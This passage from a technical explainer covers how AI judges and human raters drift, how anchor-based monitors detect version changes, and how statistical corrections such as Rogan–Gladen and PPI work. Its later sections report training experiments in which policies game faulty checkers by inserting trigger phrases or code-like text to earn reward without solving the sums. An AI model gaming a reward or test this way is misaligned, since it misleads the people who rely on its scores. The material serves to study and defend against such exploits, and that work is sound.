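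The monitor detected the change in all 60 streams on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, typically about 500 answers after it happened. Li also compared three methods on the same anchor scores. That comparison excludes alarms that came before the change, which probably explains why its HelpSteer2 figure is 97% rather than 100%.

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams (HelpSteer2 / summaries) | Version change detected (HelpSteer2 / summaries) |
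|---|---|---|
| Li's bets | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |

After calibration on unchanged streams, the Page–Hinkley test, a classical method for detecting changes, raised few false alarms but usually missed this small shift.

The new version was more lenient, so it couldn't have made the chatbot look worse. For a harder test, Li kept the same model and told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the system also got worse. With a guard window of 50 answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 on the summaries. A window of 300 reduced those numbers to 10 and 0. The only drawback of a longer window is the delay, since it doesn't affect how often the monitor raises a false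 alarm.

The method can fail with too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 answers, it detected the version change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. When Li made the judge much stricter, by 0.25, this smaller setup wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on the summaries, compared with 0 and 6 for the full-sized setup. These errors occurred because the second monitor detected the falling scores before the anchors revealed the change in the judge.

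Li reduced both the number of anchors and the frequency of rescoring in this test. The frequency may well have mattered more, since the weaker monitor collected only 45 anchor scores after the change, compared with 180 for the full monitor.

The human scores play a surprisingly small part in all this. Each gap and the baseline contain the same human scores, so on average these cancel out:

$$\text{average } g - g_0 = \frac{\text{average new score} - \text{average old score}}{2}$$

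The monitor would detect the same average shift even if every human score were wrong, because it only measures change from a baseline. It therefore can't detect a bias that was there from the start. If the first judge overrates everything by 0.2, the baseline is 0.6, and the monitor treats that as normal.

### How many anchors a monitor needs

Sunkavalli tested a simpler monitor that uses no human scores. Two versions of a judge score the same essays, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference between their scores is zero. With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes described earlier. The false alarm rate stayed between 4% and 6%. Detecting the smallest change, a drop of 19 points out of 1,000 between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

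The number of essays needed depends on how much the change in score varies from essay to essay. The standard deviation of the change was between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. Even at 47, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a 19-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the same drop is easy to distinguish from chance.

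A team would need about 560 essays with human scores for an 80% chance of detecting a 19-point offset, because judges and humans typically disagreed about an essay by around 160 points even after Sunkavalli removed each judge's average offset. Detecting drift of the same size by rescoring would take about 50 essays and no human scores, if the standard deviation is 47. A larger offset, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's 189 points, would usually show up within about ten essays, provided the team trusts the human scores.

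Sunkavalli also tried monitoring the judge's agreement with humans. This had a 77% chance of detecting the largest shift with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50. The method requires human scores, and it doesn't show which way the judge moved or how far.

### Changes that the average misses

If a new judge adds 10 points to half the anchors and subtracts 10 from the rest, the average score stays the same. Zhang and Yang therefore propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judge that runs three checks in order.

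1. Has the judge stopped distinguishing between good and bad work? If more than half its scores are identical, or it barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use it.
2. Have items changed places in the ranking by more than they do when the same version scores them twice? If so, the team should rescore old work with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Has only the overall level moved? Then a correction to the scores may be enough.

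The comparison with the same version's own noise matters because that noise can account for most of the apparent change. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, but the version change accounted for only about 12 percentage points of that. For the two Gemma versions, it accounted for 35 of 39 points.

Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the thresholds need more testing, although the audit gave a matching diagnosis for two later version changes in hosted models. Checking whether a judge separates sound work from flawed work also requires knowing which work is sound, and rescoring alone can't show that.

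### Detecting a replaced model without scoring anything

A team that uses a hosted judge can also check directly whether the model has been replaced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it gives to the most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. It detected a single step of further training in some models.

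Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't confirm any of the changes, because two providers didn't reply and two refused to give details. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per model, against $146 and $332 for the two older methods they compared.

Only 23% of the models reachable on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output text and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

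Neither method shows whether the judge's scores have changed. A provider might replace a chip or retrain the whole model, and only running the anchors can show how that affected the scores. But both methods take few resources, so they are useful as alarms for deciding when to run the anchors, and no similar alarm exists for human raters.

### Stale anchors and biased labels

Biased or outdated human scores in an anchor set do little harm to drift detection, because they cancel out when the judge's earlier and later results are compared. Even if the people who scored the anchors overvalued long answers, the judge's scores will still stay the same if its standard hasn't changed and drop if it has become stricter.

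The labels matter when the team wants to know whether a change was an improvement. Suppose the people who labelled the anchors gave long answers 10 extra points, and a new judge does not. Its scores will move away from the human ones, and the team may reject the better judge. Li also acknowledges that the meaning of a criterion can change while the labels stay the same, and suggests relabelling the anchors from time to time.

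Anchors can become unrepresentative, which also affects drift detection. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on a wider pool of proposals. The anchors understated the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool.

A change confined to one topic is even easier to miss. If 5% of the anchors concern programming and the judge becomes 0.2 stricter on those alone, the average moves by only 0.01. Li's monitor pools all topics, and betting on each topic separately would need more anchors.

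A team should therefore add recent answers to its anchor set as training goes on. Replacing the whole set at once would make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones, so the same judge has to score the old and new anchors side by side before the team removes the old ones.

### What a single comparison with humans misses

Many teams compare a judge with humans once, before they start using it. This can reveal a large offset or an obvious preference, but it misses several kinds of bias.

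Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings misses any bias that the judge and the humans share. Adding more raters of the same kind won't reveal it. A team needs a test that doesn't depend on taste, such as running a program to see whether it works, or planting a known error in a good answer and checking whether the score falls.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, which makes them harder to detect. A judge with a compressed scale scores weak answers too high and strong ones too low, so its average error is zero if the two balance.

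The humans' own drift can also distort the result. If they are 5 points stricter than usual during the week of the comparison, an accurate judge looks 5 points too lenient. Spreading the human scoring over several weeks reduces this problem, unless the humans' standard is moving steadily in one direction.

A comparison can't reveal a bias towards answers that the policy hasn't yet learned to write, such as the length bias in the three-week example. Finding one takes new human scores on new answers.

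Even regular comparisons with human scores can be slow to reveal a fixed bias. Suppose people score 100 new answers each week, and the judge and humans typically disagree about an answer by 16 points out of 100, equivalent to 160 points on Sunkavalli's essay scale. The weekly average difference then has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the judge adds 10 points to long answers, the average error reaches two standard errors only when 32% of the answers are long. A team that already suspects a length bias can compare the judge's average error on long answers with its average error on short ones. The difference between them would reach two standard errors once about 12% of the answers are long.

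## Correction with human labels: which error is easier to remove

Removing either fixed bias or rater drift requires an outside standard, usually a calibration sample of human-scored answers. The sample's usefulness depends on how long the error estimates from it stay accurate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects answers to mathematics problems. Its *sensitivity*, $Se$, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its *specificity*, $Sp$, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share $T$ of the answers is really correct, the judge accepts a share

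$$A = T \cdot Se + (1-T)(1-Sp)$$

The first term counts correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts false positives. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{A + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges, using human labels to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

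If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model gets 60% of its answers right, the judge correctly accepts 54% of all answers and wrongly accepts 12%, for a total of 66%. The formula corrects this to $(0.66 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 - 1) = 0.36/0.6$, or 60%.

The raw acceptance rate also understates progress. If the model improves from 60% to 80%, the rate rises only from 66% to 78%.

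The correction works only while the two estimated rates hold. Suppose a provider replaces the judge, or the model's wrong answers become more convincing, and specificity falls to 0.5 without anyone noticing. The judge now accepts 74% of the answers, and the old correction gives $(0.74 - 0.3)/0.6$, or 73%. The true figure is still 60%, so the corrected figure is almost as wrong as the raw one, but the team has more confidence in it.

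Much larger drops are possible. The specificity of Gupta and Joshi's checker fell from 0.68 to 0.17. If the sensitivity were 0.9 and the true accuracy 60%, a correction that still used the old specificity of 0.68 would estimate the accuracy at 95%.

Part of the problem is the denominator, Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a $J$ of 0.6 multiplies any unnoticed change in the acceptance rate by about 1.7, and dividing by 0.2 multiplies it by 5.

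### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't estimate the two rates. It measures how far the judge's acceptance rate differs from the human one on the calibration sample and subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the unlabelled answers. In the example, the judge accepts 66% of the sample and the humans accept 60%, so the team subtracts 6 percentage points.

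A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat{T} = H_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(A_{\text{rest}} - A_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $H_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the calibration sample that humans accept, and the two $A$ terms are the judge's acceptance rates on the unlabelled answers and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The team picks the value that makes the estimate most precise.

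Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The table applies the variance formulas to the judge in the example, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.6 |
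| Human labels alone | ±6.8 |
| PPI | ±5.8 |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 |

The team would do better to average the 200 human labels and ignore the judge than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, its accuracy has to exceed about 85% before their method can beat the human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They tested three pairs of models with two AI judges, using 10% of each pair's votes (41 to 49 votes) as the calibration sample. With Rogan–Gladen, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they covered nearly every possible value. The intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. Some correction was necessary, because the uncorrected interval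 never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and pair.

But 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the textbook formula. The judges in this test were weak, with a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem to have added little or nothing to the human votes.

The main argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it still works when the proportion of correct answers changes, as long as the judge keeps accepting the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones. PPI requires the judge's average error to stay the same, and that error changes when the model improves. The next table shows what each method gives if a team keeps using the labels it collected at the start.

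| Change since the team collected its labels | True accuracy | Judge's raw rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 66% | 60% | 60% |
| The model improves | 80% | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| Specificity falls to 0.5 | 60% | 74% | 73% | 68% |

When the model improves to 80%, the judge's acceptance rate is 2 points too low, but PPI still subtracts the 6 points by which it used to be too high. When specificity falls, both methods give wrong estimates, and Rogan–Gladen's is further off because its denominator magnifies the error. PPI works in all three rows if a team labels a fresh sample from the current model, so it is the better choice when new labels are available. Rogan–Gladen is better when the team has only old labels.

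### What 100 scored essays can correct

Sunkavalli tested a simpler correction on the Portuguese essays from the audit of 12 judges. For each judge, Sunkavalli picked random anchor essays, computed the judge's average difference from the human scores on them, and subtracted it from the judge's scores on 400 other essays. The table gives the typical error over 200 repetitions, averaged across judges.

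| Anchor essays | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays achieve most of the improvement, and further essays hardly help. If $s$ is the typical disagreement about individual essays that remains once the offset is gone, an offset estimated from $n$ anchors leaves an error of

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With $s$ at 159 points, the formula gives 167, 162 and 160, exactly as measured. Adding more anchors would not bring the error below 159, because the judge and the humans disagree about which essays are good. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human scores.

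Removing the offset therefore helps more when the offset is large. Nova Lite scored essays 148 points too low on average and had a typical error of 216 points. Removing the offset would reduce that error to about 157 ($\sqrt{216^2 - 148^2}$). Nova 2 Lite had an offset of only 23 points, so removing it would reduce the typical error only from 165 to 163.

Sunkavalli also tried more elaborate corrections with 100 anchors. Shifting and stretching the judge's scale reduced the error to 154, though the difference from shifting alone could be due to chance. Matching the judge's score distribution to the human one, percentile by percentile, gave an error of 178, because such a flexible method also fits random variation in a small sample.

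The disagreement that remains after correction still causes wrong pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Correcting its offset with 100 anchors changed these shares to 10% and 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the corrected judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

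Averages are much easier to correct than individual scores. Correcting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately with 100 anchors reduced the 133-point drop between them to 0.1 points on average, though a single attempt would typically be off by 6.6 points. A school could use the corrected scores to compare one year's average with the next year's, even though many individual marks would still be wrong.

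### Correcting a standard that keeps moving

Old labels remain as useful as new ones if a judge's offset stays constant, so a team can keep adding to them. Once a rater drifts, the old labels reflect a standard that the rater no longer applies.

Suppose a rater scores $n$ anchor answers every week, and the gap between the rater's score and the reference score varies across answers with standard deviation $s$. The rater also gets $d$ points stricter each week. The team averages the gaps from the last $W$ weeks and corrects this week's ratings by that average.

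That average comes from $nW$ labels, so noise contributes $s^2/(nW)$ to its squared error. It also describes the rater's standard as it was in the middle of the window, $W/2$ weeks ago. Since then the rater has moved by $dW/2$ points, which contributes the square of that amount. In total,

$$\text{squared error} = \frac{s^2}{nW} + \frac{d^2W^2}{4}$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Differentiating with respect to $W$ and setting the result to zero gives the best window:

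$$W = \sqrt[3]{\frac{2s^2}{nd^2}}$$

With a spread of 10 points, 20 labels a week and a drift of 1 point a week, the best window is the cube root of 10, or about 2.2 weeks.

| Window | Error if the rater is steady | Error if the rater drifts 1 point a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.2 weeks | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 weeks | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 weeks | 0.7 | 5.0 |

The steady rater's error keeps shrinking as labels accumulate, but this method can't bring the drifting rater's error below 1.9 points unless the team collects more labels each week. Halving the drifting rater's error takes eight times as many labels a week, compared with four times as many for a steady rater over a fixed window.

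Slow drift does much less damage. At 0.1 points a week, the best window is ten weeks and the error is 0.9 points. The formula also helps explain why Harik and colleagues' severity adjustments stopped working after a few months.

Perfectly steady drift is easier to remove than the formula implies, because a team can fit a straight line to the weekly gaps and read off its current value. This eliminates the lag but quadruples the noise term. In the example, the line has less error than the best window once there are about six weeks of labels. However, the line overshoots if the rater stops drifting or reverses direction. Uto's model of changing severity, which ties each day's estimate to the previous day's, makes a weaker assumption. After a sudden version change, which the alarms described in the previous section can help detect, the team should discard the old labels.

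A frozen judge can need the same correction. In the three-week example near the start, a judge added 10 points to long answers, and its average error grew by 5 points a week as the model wrote more of them. For a team correcting only the average, that growth is drift. With the same spread and number of labels, the best window is 0.7 weeks, which leaves an error of 3.2 points.

The team can do better if it knows that length is the cause. It can estimate the judge's error separately for short answers (0) and long ones (10), and those two numbers stay the same when the mix of short and long answers changes. Lee and colleagues suggest separate estimates of this kind, and the correction in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) depends on length as well as on the judge's score. Once someone has identified the property that triggers a frozen judge's bias, old labels on answers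 with that property remain useful, whereas a rater's drift makes them obsolete.

Correcting scores with new human labels adds the raters' own drift to those scores. Labelling only once avoids this, but the correction becomes less accurate as the answers change. A team can keep relabelling if the same raters also rescore a fixed set of old answers each time, so that the team can measure their drift and remove it before correcting the scores.

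### Linking scores through raters who drift

Testing programmes often compare two exams that different candidates took. One method is to use some of the same raters and tasks in both exams. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated how many shared raters and tasks a programme needs. The programme estimates the severity of the shared raters and the difficulty of the shared tasks from the first exam, then holds those estimates fixed while it estimates everything else in the second. It therefore attributes lower scores from the same raters on the same tasks to weaker candidates.

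In one set of simulations, 100 candidates did ten tasks, ten raters scored everything, and the second group was half a standard deviation weaker than the first. One shared rater and two shared tasks were enough for an accurate link. Uto then changed about half the shared raters and tasks between exams by random amounts. The changes in rater severity had a standard deviation of 0.10, on a scale where ability has a standard deviation of 1. An accurate link then required one or two more shared raters or tasks. Uto expects this number to rise further if the changes are larger or affect more raters.

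Large exams need more overlap even when no rater drifts. With 1,000 candidates and two of 20 raters scoring each answer, an accurate link required at least 12 shared raters and tasks in total.

The random changes in these simulations averaged zero, so extra raters helped to cancel them, but extra raters wouldn't help against drift common to all the shared raters. If every shared rater became 0.3 stricter between the exams, the method would underestimate the second group by 0.3.

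### Why a corrected average doesn't correct the reward

A team that knows its judge's average error might try to remove it from the training reward as well. If the error is a constant offset, this achieves nothing, because GRPO already subtracts it. For judges that accept or reject, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a version of Rogan–Gladen for single verdicts:

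$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - FP}{1 - FP - FN}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, $FP$ is the false positive rate and $FN$ is the false negative rate. The judge in the earlier example has $FP = 0.3$ and $FN = 0.1$, so an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.5. Averaged over the judge's errors, correct answers get 1 and wrong answers get 0, as they should.

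But GRPO cancels the correction. If the judge accepts two answers in a group of four, the raw rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, which gives +1, +1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards of 1.17, 1.17, −0.5 and −0.5 give the same result, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards.

El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change what GRPO divides by, so that updates regain the size they would have with an accurate judge. They tested the correction with two small language models and two reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, mostly using a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Final accuracy rose in all four combinations, by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points.

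Chance may explain some of these gains. In a separate comparison with ordinary GRPO, the team also tried correcting the rewards without changing the divisor. By their algebra, this is equivalent to no correction, yet for one of the reward models accuracy was 72.8% with it and 76.5% without it. If equivalent methods can differ by 3.7 points, an improvement of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence that correction helps.

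Restoring the size of an update also doesn't change its direction. Suppose 30% of wrong answers open with a confident phrase, and the judge accepts all of these and rejects all other wrong answers. The false positive rate is still 0.3, and the average corrected reward for a wrong answer is zero. But a wrong answer gets 1.17 with the phrase and −0.5 without it, so training teaches the policy to use the phrase. As the phrase spreads, the false positive rate rises towards 100%, and the correction no longer keeps the average at zero.

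Cai and colleagues' formula assumes that the judge's error rates don't depend on the answer. They acknowledge that if the rates do depend on it, the formula corrects only an overall rate and leaves some bias behind. This is a realistic danger, because in work they cite, AI judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

One experiment did include errors that depended on format. The simulated checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to about 31%. The corrected values went straight to the policy update so that GRPO couldn't cancel the correction. However, the false positive rate was 20% for every format, so no format made a wrong answer more likely to pass. The policy could learn to avoid formats in which the checker often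 rejected correct answers, but that does no harm. The test therefore doesn't show that the correction works against an error the policy can exploit.

When only some answers trigger an error, a team has to change the scores of those answers to remove it from the reward. If the team knows that the judge adds 10 points to long answers, it can subtract 10 points from those answers alone, which changes the comparisons within a group. The team needs to know both the trigger and the size of the effect, and it can't learn either from a single average.

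### Error rates on a new model's answers

Every correction so far uses error rates measured on one set of answers to adjust scores on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which audits how well judges' calibration carries over between subject areas, treats calibration as a property of a judge and the answers it scores, not of the judge alone.

A judge's error rates can differ between two models even when both answer the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

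| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

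Fiedler recommends checking whether $J$ differs between the models before sharing a correction. That check would have caught the biology case but not the mathematics one, where the difference in $J$ was small enough to be chance. The two models were practically tied in mathematics, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

During training, the new model is the same policy after a few thousand more updates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated their reward models' error rates only once, before training. They made the wrong answers for this test by altering numbers in correct ones, and one reward model accepted only 2% of them. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot, especially after training has favoured the ones that pass, so the actual false positive rate could be much higher. The next section covers experiments that measured such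 rates during training.

Cai and colleagues update their estimate of the false negative rate during training. Their main scorer is a rule-based checker that often rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. They send a random share of its rejections to a small language model for a second opinion, and average the resulting rate over a sliding window so that it follows the policy as it changes. As before, the choice of window is a compromise between noise and lag. With this correction, accuracy on the six benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker alone for all four models tested.

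This procedure covers only rejected answers and treats every accepted one as correct. That is reasonable for a strict checker, but it would never reveal an exploitable error, since those are all among the accepted answers. A team using an AI judge would also need to get a second opinion on accepted answers.

Landesberg and Narayan propose checking a correction again for every new policy or period. The team using the correction labels a small random sample of the new answers and tests whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the team either estimates a new correction or stops reporting absolute scores. Landesberg and Narayan tried this with five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-5's scores in place of trusted human labels. A correction learned on one policy also worked for a near-copy of it, a stronger model and a model with a different prompt.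 It failed on a policy designed to be unhelpful, overrating its answers by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also tried reweighting old answers instead of collecting new ones, giving more weight to those the new policy was likely to write. Even with stabilised weights, this ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 94% when they scored fresh answers with the corrected judge. The old policy had rarely written the kind of answer typical of the new one, and reweighting cannot add answers that are missing from the data.

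## Training experiments with a fixed, faulty judge

To learn how a policy will respond to a judge's errors, researchers train it against a checker with known faults and score the same answers with a correct checker that doesn't affect training. If the faulty checker's score rises while the correct checker's score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting an error. The faulty checker's error rates on a fixed set of answers wouldn't show this. Most of these experiments use mathematics, code or factual questions, where a correct checker exists.

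### Random errors as a baseline

The simplest faulty checker errs at random. If it accepts a share $FP$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $FN$ of correct ones, a correct answer earns $1 - FN$ on average and a wrong one earns $FP$. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - FN - FP$$

This gap is Youden's $J$, the quantity that Cai and colleagues divide by in their correction. Gupta and Joshi explain that only this gap guides training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. The judge in the earlier example had a $J$ of 0.6, so its signal is 40% weaker than a perfect judge's but still favours correct answers.

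Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of wrong answers to a question, $p$, changes under idealised GRPO:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems with random errors in the rewards. Accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below.

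False positives and false negatives can harm training by different amounts at the same $J$, because they affect $\sigma$ differently. Suppose 85% of answers are wrong and $J$ is 0.3. A checker with 10% false positives and 60% false negatives has a $J/\sigma$ of 0.85. Swapping the two rates lowers it to 0.63, so the policy learns about a quarter more slowly. This fits the experiment, where accuracy at $J = 0.3$ ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with a clean checker.

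The baseline is only a rough guide to real training runs. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. At that rate $J$ is 0.4, and the formula predicts only slower learning.

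### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

Gupta and Joshi base their distinction between random errors and errors with a trigger on controlled experiments in arithmetic. They trained a Qwen model and an OLMo model for 500 steps on sums such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. At the difficulty they chose, both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker. In each run they planted one type of error and left it unchanged throughout. The table gives the models' accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

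| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers not in that format | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
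| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The fixed false negatives did little lasting harm, because the policy could avoid them by writing the same correct answer in a format the checker accepted. The most extreme version rejected every answer in English, so at first almost nothing passed. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. These errors mostly delay learning, though a delay can lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length. OLMo, trained with one of the two format errors, was 9 points behind after 500 steps.

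Fixed false positives are worse because training does not penalize them. Once every answer contains the opening word, the checker accepts them all. Every score in a group is then the same, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and training stops improving accuracy on the sums.

The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how much the models' accuracy would suffer. In one variant, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, but only on one side of it. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, yet the models ended up less accurate than with the full range, probably because training pushed them to err in the same direction on every sum.

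### Why one trigger word did more damage

The two trigger words in the table had different effects on Qwen. With the opening word, it mostly wrote the word and then worked through the sum as usual. With the name of the programming language, it wrote code-like text and then put an arbitrary number in the answer box.

To measure this difference, the experimenters defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*,

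$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a correct checker. If a group has two correct and two wrong answers, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger that appears only in the two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −1, and one that appears in one of each has 0.

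They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. The table shows four examples.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording from the first step of a sum | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| Wording from a later step of a sum | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
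| An offer to check the answer | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| Part of the question's own instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appeared alongside correct working led to a plateau. The model inserted them wherever it could but still did the calculations. The last two phrases had nearly the same negative conditional advantage, but the rarer one disappeared and did no harm, while the more common one became dominant and the model repeated the instructions instead of answering.

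A likely reason is that a trigger's advantage shrinks as the policy gets more sums right. A guaranteed reward of 1 is 0.8 above the average when the policy gets 20% of sums right, but only 0.1 above when it gets 90% right. A rare trigger that appears with bad answers may lose most of its advantage before it spreads far.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The product is a useful shorthand, but it doesn't rank the damage in these four examples on its own. It is −0.008 for the harmless phrase, −0.017 for the disastrous one, and positive for both phrases that caused a plateau. It is safer to consider the two numbers separately, because the sign of the advantage indicates whether exploiting the trigger would cause a plateau or a collapse, while the frequency helps to show whether a harmful trigger will spread.

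The policy, not the checker, determines how often the flaw is triggered. When training started from a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the name of the programming language, so the same flaw that had reduced accuracy to 0.6% had no effect.

A company's own training run offers some support for this approach outside experiments with planted errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted how behaviours would spread during reinforcement learning by multiplying each behaviour's initial share of answers by its average advantage. This advantage comes from the reward used in training and predicts which behaviours will spread, whereas $C(t)$ comes from a correct checker and predicts how much harm they will do.

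### Triggers that work only half the time

The arithmetic experiments also tested a checker that responded to a trigger only some of the time, at random. When the name of the programming language worked as a trigger 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first, recovered after about step 100 and ended below the level reached with a correct checker. When it worked 50% of the time, neither model exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct checker.

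Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but the trigger's average reward explains it better. The conditional advantage comes from a correct checker, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty checker responds to the trigger. A wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, which is above the policy's average reward when it gets 20% of its sums right, but below it once the policy gets more than half right. With a trigger that always works, the reward for a wrong answer never falls below the policy's average.

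This result is limited evidence about human raters whose standards change over time. A trigger that works at random half the time resembles a large pool of raters in which half like a certain phrase and each answer goes to a random rater, rather than one rater whose taste changes over several weeks. A trigger that works every time for the first 250 steps and never for the last 250 also works half the time on average. But the policy can exploit it throughout the first 250 steps, and by the end of them it may have lost its other ways of answering.

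### Which flaw a policy exploits first

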